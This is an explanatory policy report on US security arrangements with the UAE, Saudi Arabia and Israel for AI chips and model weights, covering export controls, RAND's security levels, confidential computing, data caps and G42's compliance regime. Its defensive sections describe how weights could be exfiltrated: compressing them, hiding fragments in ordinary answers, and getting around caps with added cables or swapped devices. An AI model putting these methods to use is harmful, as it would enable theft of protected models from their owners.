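# US cooperation on AI security standards with the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Israel, and the obstacles it faces

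## The four governments and what they would be protecting

The United States is working out with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Israel how to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) technology secure abroad. The two Gulf states are building very large data centres and filling them with American chips. American officials want assurance that the chips will stay there, that China cannot use them, and that nobody will copy the AI models running on them or destroy the sites. Israel buys the same kind of chips and has a large cybersecurity industry. The United States has mostly dealt with the three countries separately, but since December 2025 it has also brought partners together in Pax Silica, a US-led group of states that aims to secure the AI supply chain.

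The UAE and Israel have had diplomatic relations since 2020, when they signed the Abraham Accords, a set of American-brokered agreements between Israel and Arab states. Saudi Arabia has never recognised Israel and has no diplomatic relations with it. Diplomats call establishing such relations "normalisation".

### Chips, models and weights

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once. *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026), a primer for the Middle East Institute in Washington, explains that most are graphics processing units, which engineers first designed to draw images. A leading model needs thousands of these chips, wired together in a data centre that supplies power, cooling and network connections. Companies give a data centre's size as the electricity it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). *We Will Export Data Instead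 of Oil* (Zalayat, 2026), a paper for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, compares one chip's electricity consumption with that of a suburban household, and a 5 GW site's with New York City's.

Developers train a model by feeding it enormous quantities of data and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it to improve its predictions. The final numbers are the model weights. Training a leading model uses a great many closely connected chips for weeks or months. To run the model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of some chips, which use them to compute an answer to each request. A single answer takes little computing, but the computing continues for as long as people use the model.

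Even a data centre that only answers users' questions therefore holds something worth stealing, a working copy of the weights. A thief who copies that file gets the trained model without paying for the training, and the theft may go unnoticed because the owner's copy stays where it was. The thief still needs chips to run the model, though far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

### Four things to protect

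The oldest worry about chips is diversion, their transfer to an unauthorised user or country. The usual safeguards are record-keeping and inspection. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Chavez (2025) expected American licences for both Gulf states to require logs, audits and inspection rights, and to prohibit Chinese-origin technology and personnel.

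But a company can also use chips in a data centre over a network, without the chips changing hands, which is called remote access. If a Chinese developer rented computing time in Abu Dhabi through a front company, an inspector who counted the chips would find none missing. It is more useful to check who the customer is, who owns it and what it runs. When the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the two governments promised stronger customer checks of this kind, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The governments also reserved the campus's computing power for American "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers.

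Weights need computer security: encryption, strict limits on who can read the file, and isolation of the machines that hold it. Chavez reports that Microsoft considered what it called a "vault within a vault" for its equipment in Emirati data centres, which would have closed off the chips and the weights both physically and in software. The host government may also pose a risk. Zalayat notes that in the UAE one man, the president's brother Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, oversees both AI development and the intelligence services, and that a popular Emirati messaging app turned out to be a government spying tool. Some companies may therefore hesitate to store weights in the Gulf at all. A standard for weights has to protect them from the host government as well as from outside attackers, which makes it awkward to negotiate with that government.

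The governments would also have to protect the data centres physically and vet the people who work in them. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE, and their services were still disrupted six months later (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). Encryption does not protect against such attacks. Vetting is difficult because the Gulf states have too few trained engineers of their own and recruit abroad. Whoever does it must check people from many countries, including some whose records neither Washington nor the host government can easily examine.

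### The companies and their sites

G42, founded in 2018, is the UAE's leading AI company and, by Chavez's account, is effectively under state control. Microsoft bought a minority stake for $1.5 billion in 2024 and took a seat on the board. G42's subsidiary Khazna builds and runs data centres. In 2024, G42 and Mubadala, an Emirati state-owned investment company, launched MGX, a firm that invests in AI infrastructure.

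Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as the first phase of the planned 5 GW UAE–US AI Campus outside Abu Dhabi, though many writers use the name for the whole campus. G42 reportedly owns and pays for the cluster. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December 2026 that the first two buildings, for 200 MW of the planned 1 GW, were complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that they were only then entering commissioning, the testing that precedes normal operation. Reuters had reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that the UAE was replacing the single campus with smaller, dispersed and hardened sites, but it could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan.

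Humain is the Saudi counterpart, a state-owned company that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman set up in May 2025 under the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. On 1 November 2026 the national oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain, leaving the fund with 51%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026). Aramco is to put in about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, and Humain plans 3 GW of data centres by 2030, according to Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026). In January 2026 Zalayat counted twenty computing centres that Humain already operated, but gave no figure for their power. Humain's recent additions are small compared with the 3 GW target. The latest is 84 MW, of which 50 MW is for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain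 expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

These projects differ in who runs the machines, which matters more for security than who owns the land. Under Microsoft's arrangement with G42, the Emirati company owns the data centre while Microsoft operates its own cloud inside it. At Stargate UAE, Chavez expected American companies to operate the models and cloud services in G42's buildings. In Saudi Arabia, Amazon was to run the servers of a joint "AI Zone", but Humain was to own and operate the whole of its Nvidia-based "AI factories". An American operator can apply its own security rules abroad much as it does at home, and American courts have jurisdiction over it if it fails to. Where Humain runs everything, Washington depends on a Saudi state company to keep the machines secure, and on whatever conditions and inspections Washington has negotiated.

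### What each side wants

The Gulf states expect oil to matter less, so they are spending oil revenue on their building programme. Saudi Arabia still produces about 9% of the world's crude, but Soliman describes AI as a hedge against declining revenue and influence, and as a source of military and economic power. Zalayat adds a security motive. For decades the Gulf supplied energy in return for American protection. When Iran attacked Saudi oil facilities in 2019 and Washington did not respond, Gulf rulers concluded, in Zalayat's reading, that oil no longer secured that protection, but that data centres on which American companies depend might. This would explain why they want American companies in the data centres as well as American chips.

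The Gulf states have a good deal to offer. The ruling families of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar control roughly $3.5 trillion in sovereign wealth, by Zalayat's figures. The three countries generate more electricity than their populations use, while much of the world is short of it. They also have plenty of desert land, and the undersea cables that join Europe, Asia and Africa run past their coasts. But they cannot make the hardware, so they depend on chips from American designers, above all Nvidia.

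The United States has a commercial interest in cooperating, since American companies sell the chips and cloud services and Gulf funds invest in American AI. It also wants to keep China out. A region that builds on American technology has less reason to build on Huawei's, and Soliman thinks the Gulf states could still pursue their plans with Chinese help, though more slowly, if Washington refused them. The two sides' aims conflict over control. Gulf governments want "AI sovereignty", meaning that they hold the data, models and infrastructure themselves, and almost any American security condition would reduce that control. To explain why they care, Zalayat points to September 2025, when Microsoft came under international pressure over the war in Gaza and cut the Israeli military off from part of its cloud and AI offering.

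Israel's position is more mixed. Zalayat warns that the Gulf's rise is rapidly eroding Israel's old technological lead, while also creating an opportunity for cooperation. Israel's most obvious contribution would be cybersecurity, an industry that veterans of its military intelligence units helped to build and that has long experience of Iranian attacks. Israeli companies could supply tools for guarding a Gulf data centre, but a Saudi state company might not give them access.

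### How American export control works

American export controls can still apply to a chip after it leaves the country. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A company in Riyadh may therefore need permission from BIS to pass its chips to another Saudi company.

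Whether a shipment needs an export licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the purpose. BIS can refuse an application or grant it with conditions, which may include security measures. A licence exception lets an exporter who meets its published terms ship an item without applying, though the item remains controlled. How a destination is treated depends largely on the Country Groups in which BIS places it. Group A is for favoured partners, and its subgroup A:5 receives the most favourable treatment on licence exceptions, as National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains. Group B is broad and gives access to some exceptions. Group D covers countries that raise concerns: D:1 for national security, D:2 for nuclear matters, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missiles and D:5 for countries under an American arms embargo,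 including China.

A country can belong to several groups at once. The UAE was in Group B but also in D:3 and D:4. As a result, until July 2026 an American company could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile-technology controls at an Emirati defence fair, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

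Advanced AI chips have separate rules, which formally require a licence for every destination. BIS has said that it enforces this requirement only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that are not also in A:5 or A:6. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May that companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau need a licence wherever they are, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the requirement by opening a subsidiary in Dubai or Tel Aviv. Just before July 2026, the three partners stood as follows.

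| Country | Group A | Group B | Group D | Did BIS enforce the licence requirement for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | None | Yes | D:3, D:4 | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | None | Yes | D:3, D:4 | Yes |
| Israel | A:6 | Yes | D:2, D:3, D:4 | No |

Israel belongs to none of the four international export-control regimes that correspond to columns A:1 to A:4. In Group A it appears only in A:6, a tier below A:5 with narrower licence exceptions. BIS's current table, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, still lists Saudi Arabia in Groups B and D but not in Group A. BIS put the UAE in A:5 on 10 July 2026 and let named recipients there receive AI chips without a licence.

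So Israel carried more marks of concern than either Gulf state but had easier access to chips. That access rests on BIS's enforcement policy, which BIS could change without rewriting the Country Groups. It also left Washington with less leverage, because most Israeli buyers had no licence to which American officials could attach security terms. Officials did use licences to set such terms for Gulf data centres. When they approved the first exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia at the end of 2025, Zalayat reports, they required both countries to keep those systems separate from anything using Huawei technology.

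### Standards, permissions and declarations

A security standard is a stated set of protective measures together with a way to check that they are in place. An engineer can build to it, and an auditor can fail a building that falls short. Officials and journalists often use the word "standards" for export permissions and political declarations as well. An export permission settles who may receive an item. Its conditions may include a standard, or it may require no protective measures at all. A political declaration records what governments intend. It can lead to a standard later, but it does not specify which measures a data centre must take or who will inspect them. The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine Pax Silica partners signed in November 2026, is a political declaration.

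At the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, the UAE committed itself to "stringent measures to prevent diversion", but the U.S. Department of Commerce did not list the measures in its announcement or name anyone to check them. Five months later, Chavez found that the detailed security conditions and the means of enforcing them were still unresolved. The July 2026 rule then allowed G42 to receive chips without a licence. Other Emirati companies can apply for the same treatment, and BIS will judge them case by case, partly on their "compliance capabilities and track record". The Federal Register notice names the approved companies and sets an expiry date for G42's approval, but it does not specify how a data centre should be guarded.

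## What it takes to protect model weights in a foreign data centre

A security specification for a data centre would have to treat chips and model weights differently. An inspector can count the chips, but the weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. The companies that build the leading models do not claim they could stop a determined government from obtaining the weights, even from data centres in their home countries.

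### What weight security means

Weight security means the measures that stop unauthorised people from accessing a model's weights. The evaluation group METR uses the term this way in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its comparison of twelve companies' published policies. The term does not cover power cuts, damage to the building, or misuse of a model through its owner's online service.

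In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies that worked for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, exploited a software flaw and obtained a key to its service. They had access to a restricted model for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to a cybersecurity commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This was possible because the contractors had only been sending requests to a model on servers that Anthropic controlled. Anthropic could not have cut off their access if they had copied the weights.

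Theft of model weights is harder to contain than theft of chips. The owner of a stolen chip can find it missing at the next count and can sometimes disable it remotely, and the thief gains only that chip. A thief who copies the weights can make unlimited further copies, which the owner cannot recall. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, noted that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked and could not be recalled.

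RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to guard than a laboratory's other secrets. The file is very large, and most people who use a model never need to read the whole file. Training know-how is harder to contain because it is scattered across code, documents and people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which described this problem, noted that even a brief conversation can give some of it away. A foreign data centre that only runs finished models therefore puts the weights at risk but little of the know-how. If researchers also train models there, both are at risk.

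### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. From this it derived five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Main measures it adds |
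|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic encryption, a commercial cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights on servers only, managed encryption keys, guarded buildings, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few central copies, narrow software interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
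| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, isolated storage, audited hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

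The same government can be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5, the top two of RAND's security levels. SL4 is meant to stop operations that an attacker can mount more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 is meant to stop operations that even the strongest states run only a handful of. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

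The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but much less about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND described its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The lists set out measures but do not assign anyone to check them, so they do not meet the earlier definition of a security standard.

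Most of RAND's analysis assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly. RAND warned that companies will find protecting them significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. In the Gulf, this caveat matters more than the security levels, because a data centre that would qualify for SL4 in Virginia might not qualify in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh with identical equipment.

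### Where the laboratories and standard-setters stand

No leading laboratory appears to have said publicly that it meets SL4 or SL5. Lisa Thiergart, who leads work on a successor to RAND's top level, estimated in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, that most labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She said this was "not publicly stated anywhere". *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an independent analysis, puts the leading companies broadly at SL3.

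Anthropic has been unusually explicit about the limits of its security, which it rates on its own scale with a confusingly similar name. Its "ASL-3" protections aim to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. According to the commentary on its August 2026 report, they do not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown attacks, and Anthropic stated that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets that standard. Until May 2025 the exclusion covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but Anthropic then extended it to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. In a Gulf data centre, a technician working for the host country's intelligence service would be an obvious threat, and the exclusion covers such a person.

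Companies recommend stronger security than they commit to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but does not commit Anthropic to reaching that level on its own. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* also refers to RAND's levels, up to SL4. A Future of Life Institute (2025) comparison of company policies found that Google's framework omits the measures themselves because Google expects them to "evolve substantially".

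A government standard could fill this gap, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI standards body, does not appear to have published one for weights. The most detailed attempt comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 with engineers from AI companies, data-centre operators and government. In March 2026 it issued a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft supplements an existing US government catalogue of security controls, so organisations that already use the catalogue can see what they would have to add. The standard is meant to withstand an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chip design, and is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or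 2029.

The draft would not suit most of the data centres being built in the Gulf, because it forbids any connection between the protected network and the outside world. A data centre that runs AI models for customers over the internet cannot comply. RAND had encountered the same problem and called for new hardware that could serve customers at SL5. SL4 is the highest level that anyone has described in enough detail to apply at a commercial site in the Gulf.

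It is also undecided who would enforce a standard. In a separate study, RAND outlined four options: a regime that the government enforces, a programme that authorises developers for federal use, an industry consortium that grants certification, and self-regulation with government help. All four concern a government and its own industry. In the Gulf, an enforcer would also need the host country's consent to enter the data centre.

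### Encryption and confidential computing

The simplest protection is to encrypt the weights before they leave the United States and to keep the key there. A thief who takes the disks in Abu Dhabi then has an unreadable file. The data-centre operator could not surrender the key to a local court because it would not have it. The American owner could also refuse to release the key again after a dispute, which would stop the model at its next restart. A Gulf government that wants "AI sovereignty" may see this as a way for foreigners to shut down models in its own data centre.

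Encrypting the weights in storage is not enough, because the machine must decrypt them before its chips can run the model. Confidential computing tries to keep the decrypted weights inside the chip.

1. When the chip starts, it records a digital fingerprint of the software controlling it and signs the record with a secret that the manufacturer built into it.
2. The owner, who may be on another continent, checks the signature and the fingerprint. Engineers call this remote attestation.
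3. If both are right, the owner sends the decryption key in a form that only this chip can read.
4. The chip shuts the surrounding computer out of its memory, decrypts the weights and does the calculation.
5. It encrypts everything again before the surrounding computer regains access.

If every step works, a local administrator with full control of the server still cannot read the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured the technique, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips are not independently protected, because they rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would release alone.

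The most serious gap is physical access, because commercial suppliers design confidential computing on the assumption that nobody will physically attack the hardware. A government that controls the building could send a server to a laboratory and keep it there for months. The SL5 draft therefore calls for chips that detect tampering and can erase their secrets. Thiergart and colleagues warn that these features take years to develop, and that buyers must press for them while the manufacturer is still designing the chip.

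### Limits on outgoing data

Because a weights file is so large, a defender can also slow its theft by limiting how much data leaves the building. A model with one trillion parameters (the learned numbers), each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. The time a thief needs to copy it depends on the speed of the connection.

| Outgoing connection | Time to send one terabyte |
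|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | About 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | About 22 hours |
| A cap of 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days |

On the fastest connection, the theft could be over before anyone read the first alarm. With the daily cap, it would take ten days even if the thief used the whole allowance and left nothing for customers, which somebody would notice. A thief who hid in ordinary traffic and used only 5% of the allowance would need 200 days.

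The cap might hardly affect ordinary customers. If an answer takes up 4,000 bytes, roughly a page or two of English, 100 gigabytes is enough for 25 million answers a day. Images and video would use up the allowance much faster.

Another advantage of a cap on outgoing data is that it does not depend on recognising the attack. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a site, no method can steal more than that. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit built into hardware so that an intruder who has taken over the software cannot raise it. Anthropic lists limits on outgoing data among the ten controls for its own weights, according to the commentary on its August report.

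Compression can help both defenders and thieves. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* shows that a site can shrink its text answers a great deal, which lets the defender tighten the cap without turning customers away. But thieves can shrink weights too, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) finds that this makes theft faster than the file size suggests. In the example, halving the file would cut the time from ten days to five, so a cap based on the full file size would be too high.

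The cap also fails if the owner keeps the same model at ten sites, each with its own allowance, because a thief with access to all of them could take a tenth of the model from each in a single day. It does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and it gives little protection to a small model, whose file may be no larger than a day's legitimate output. It also does not prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper imitation on a model's answers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for customers.

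The best reason to combine a cap on outgoing data with checks on its content is that an intruder could steal the weights slowly enough to stay under the cap. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes testing whether the model would really have produced the outgoing messages, since an intruder might hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. It also recommends that the server send messages only in response to requests. An intruder inside the building would then need a partner outside to keep sending requests, and checks on customers' identities might expose the partner.

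A host state usually has power over the cables and telephone companies outside the data centre, but that alone does not defeat a cap on data transfers, which is enforced inside the building. Someone could get around the cap by laying a second cable or swapping the limiting device during maintenance, so its protection depends on the owner's control of the room it is in. The host state also controls what crosses its borders. The SL5 draft requires couriers to carry any transfer above the cap on encrypted disks, so a new model might reach Abu Dhabi through Emirati customs. Officers there could seize the disks but could not read them without the key.

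### People, buildings and suppliers

Two-person access means that no one can copy or move the weights alone. A system can enforce this by splitting a key between two people, so that neither part works without the other. This works well against a single bribed employee, but it is weaker if both people live in the host country, where the same officials can pressure them both. Keeping the second approver in the United States would reduce this risk, though the time difference would slow some repairs in the Gulf.

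RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought a limit that low was unnecessary or impractical.

Vetting is meant to keep unreliable people out. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of clearance, with verified interviews and intensive monitoring at the top. Only people with the highest grade could enter the most sensitive rooms unescorted, and always in pairs. They describe this as the closest a private company can come to a government clearance, and leave open whether it is good enough. Vetting is harder abroad because the host government issues the workers' residence permits and may hold the only useful records about them. If the company asks that government for help with vetting, it lets a possible attacker help choose the staff.

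American licence terms for the Emirati site that Microsoft runs restricted entry by personnel from embargoed countries or blacklisted organisations, according to Kody McKinley, a former US Army special operations soldier, in War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025). That restriction covers Chinese government engineers, for example, but not Emirati ones.

The last group of measures covers the equipment and the building. An attacker who alters a chip in the factory can add a weakness that bypasses every later defence. The SL5 draft therefore calls for approved suppliers, and for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests of critical components before they enter service and periodically afterwards. It also calls for rooms with no windows or wireless devices, shielded against the faint radio signals that computers give off. RAND adds frequent searches for hidden devices, citing a $180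 USB cable that can give an attacker full control of a computer.

A foreign host may own the building, choose the contractors and hold the equipment at the port. Inspectors can offset some of this control if they are allowed to arrive unannounced and open the machines. McKinley proposes that American auditors should also be able to read a log of every access to the weights, and that computing allowances should shrink automatically if forbidden suppliers or staff appear. G42's Regulated Technology Environment, its compliance regime for controlled American technology, addresses some of these risks in the UAE.

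These measures differ in how much they rely on the host government. A key held in the United States, remote attestation and an American second approver still work even if the local authorities turn hostile, while guards, vetting and inspections need their cooperation. An American company worried about the host government should rely mainly on the first three, but today's chips are weakest in this area because their makers have not designed them to withstand a prolonged physical attack.

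### Three hosting cases

Suppose first that an American company runs a closed model in Abu Dhabi. RUSI (2026), a British defence institute, defines a closed model as one that customers can reach only through the owner's interface, while the weights stay private. All the problems above apply, and the host government, which is also the landlord, might try to steal the weights. Anthropic recommends about SL4 for the most dangerous models, a level that no laboratory appears to claim even in the United States. An American company that put such a model in the UAE today would be relying on the government's restraint as well as its own engineering.

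That trust may be reasonable, since the UAE would lose its supply of chips if Washington caught it stealing. Anthropic's policy also allows for such trust among members of a credible, enforced safety regime, who would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights and would design their security against the strongest attackers outside the regime. But a promise not to steal is useful only if someone can detect a breach, and stolen weights can be hard to detect because copying a file leaves the original in place.

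The company can also limit what a thief could steal. In *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies while helping the Gulf states build secure data centres. A company could similarly send only its second-best models abroad. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests having a weaker model write the full answers and send short questions to a stronger one behind a very tight data limit. The weaker model could run in Abu Dhabi and the stronger one in Texas, though customers would lose some quality and speed.

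The security concern changes when a Gulf company trains its own model. The Emirati state effectively controls G42, for example, so it has little need to steal the company's weights. American officials would mainly want assurance that a model trained on American chips will not end up in China, through theft or by agreement. They have no claim to the weights, so they would have to get that assurance by attaching conditions to the chips.

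G42 has published a framework with four levels of protection for model weights. The lowest allows open release. The third requires encryption, approval by several people and continual checks on every user and device, and an auditor could test a data centre against much of this. The summary of the fourth lists only "maximum security measures", which is too vague for an auditor to fail a data centre on. If American engineers helped with the training, they would also transfer know-how, which could not be recovered by protecting the weights.

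Anyone may download the weights of an openly released model. RAND excluded such models from its study because securing one particular copy serves no purpose. American-held keys and strict limits on outgoing data would raise costs in a Gulf data centre without protecting any secret. The US government would still care about the chips and who rents them, and customers would still need assurance that nobody has tampered with the copy they use or is reading their requests. If a Saudi ministry trained an open model further on its own confidential records, the new weights could reveal some of their contents and would need protection.

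## How the United States set security terms for the UAE

From 2023, the United States relied on a licence requirement for advanced chips to set security terms for Emirati data centres. It does not appear to have published a security standard that those data centres must meet. The UAE could not build them without the chips, so American officials could demand protective measures before approving a shipment. Most of the security terms in the UAE began either as conditions on these approvals or as promises that G42 made to win them. In July 2026, BIS dropped the licence requirement for G42 and several other recipients, and it became much less clear what kept the terms in force.

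### From company assurances to a government framework

The earliest terms came in April 2024, when Microsoft bought a stake in G42 and the two companies announced an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they had developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the agreement's standards as binding and lists the areas they cover as cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, but does not give the measures themselves. Because the agreement accompanied Microsoft's investment, it offered no obvious way to govern chips that G42 bought from other suppliers.

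In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to set terms for the whole world through its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export the most advanced chips to any country and sorted countries into tiers with different access. It put the UAE in a restricted tier. A data-centre operator could avoid applying for a licence for each shipment by becoming a "validated end user". To qualify, it had to meet published requirements for computer security, physical security, staff vetting and independence from Chinese suppliers, and report regularly to BIS. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models.

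This was the closest thing to a security standard that Washington has issued for foreign data centres. An operator could read the requirements before building anything, and BIS could withhold or withdraw the status if the operator didn't meet them.

BIS never put the requirements into practice. According to the law firm Covington, companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS officials not to enforce it. The administration had still not formally repealed the rule in July 2026. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that month that the administration no longer planned to replace it. Covington notes that BIS still uses one part of the rule, the worldwide licence requirement, to control chips going to the UAE. The administration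 can therefore still refuse a shipment, but operators no longer have a published list of the measures they would need to take to get approval.

Two days after that announcement, President Trump unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, and the two governments agreed on a framework called the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Under the Commerce Department's four-paragraph *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the United States would support the campus "while meeting robust US security standards", the UAE would invest in American digital infrastructure, and a working group would start monitoring progress within 30 days. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same wording under the same title, and neither government identified the standards.

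Officials spoke emphatically in public about security terms that the text left imprecise. Combs reports in *UAE ambassador promotes technology security of AI acceleration plans with US* that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote of "rigorous security guarantees" against diversion and unauthorised access. Combs also cites an estimate by Lennart Heim, then at RAND, that the full campus could support 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips, more than any other AI project announced at the time.

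### The November 2025 licences

The framework did not authorise any exports. Hussain (2026), in the New Lines Institute report *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, describes a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import about 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. But BIS still had to license each sale, and for six months it approved little. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a critical analysis of the later UAE rule, attributes the delay partly to officials' concerns about sensitive technology and partly to pressure on the UAE to make the investments it had promised.

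G42 used security as its argument for getting the chips. In October 2025 the administration reportedly left G42 out of a deal that let a limited set of companies receive Nvidia chips. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that G42 responded that it had the protocols to house the most advanced chips safely and to own them. Ownership mattered because Washington could instead have sent chips only to American companies operating in the UAE and relied on them for security.

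On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Just Security estimates that this would fill a 100 MW data centre in each country. G42's allowance was 7% of the yearly number in the preliminary agreement that Hussain describes, and less than 2% of Heim's figure for the finished campus. A small first approval limited the damage if something went wrong. It also gave G42 a strong reason to comply, since nearly all the chips it wanted were still to come.

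The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. It assigned BIS to monitor compliance. BIS was still "engaging" with the companies about the requirements, as Pietsch (2025) also reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, so officials may not have settled the details when they announced the approvals. American law generally keeps licensing information confidential, so outsiders cannot read the final terms. According to Zalayat's account, described earlier, one term is that the licensed systems be kept separate from Huawei technology. Just Security adds that export licences limited China's ability to use Emirati data centres remotely.

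A confidential licence can still give BIS strong leverage over a company. BIS can demand reports, penalise a breach and refuse the next application, and a company that plans to expand for years will need many more approvals. Deliveries had barely begun when BIS changed the system. The Emirati ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch of chips had arrived, and Just Security found no evidence of a further delivery to G42 before the July rule.

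### The Regulated Technology Environment

G42 said its own compliance regime, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern the licensed chips. G42 built the regime and secured approval for it under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines, according to Inc. Arabia's *The UAE's G42 Receives US Approval for Advanced Artificial Intelligence Chip Exports*.

The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Al Otaiba (2025), gave the fullest official description of the terms so far in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*. Emirati organisations must obtain approval before acquiring controlled American technology, and must then follow "extensive physical and cybersecurity protocols". Auditors inspect them regularly, third parties validate the results, and both governments exercise "active oversight". Al Otaiba also presented American companies' involvement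 as a safeguard.

After American and Emirati officials met on 26 March 2026, the State Department acknowledged G42's progress in building an "already operational" Regulated Technology Environment, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department also promised the UAE continued access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance", but did not say what G42 had demonstrated.

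None of these statements includes the protocols, the auditors' names, any audit results or what happens after a failed audit. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a building's defences would help an attacker. But G42 could name its auditors and the standard they audit against without revealing much, as cloud companies routinely do. In a later speech Al Otaiba called the regime "rigorous and transparent". It may be transparent to American officials, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would stop a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, so they cannot place it on RAND's scale of security levels.

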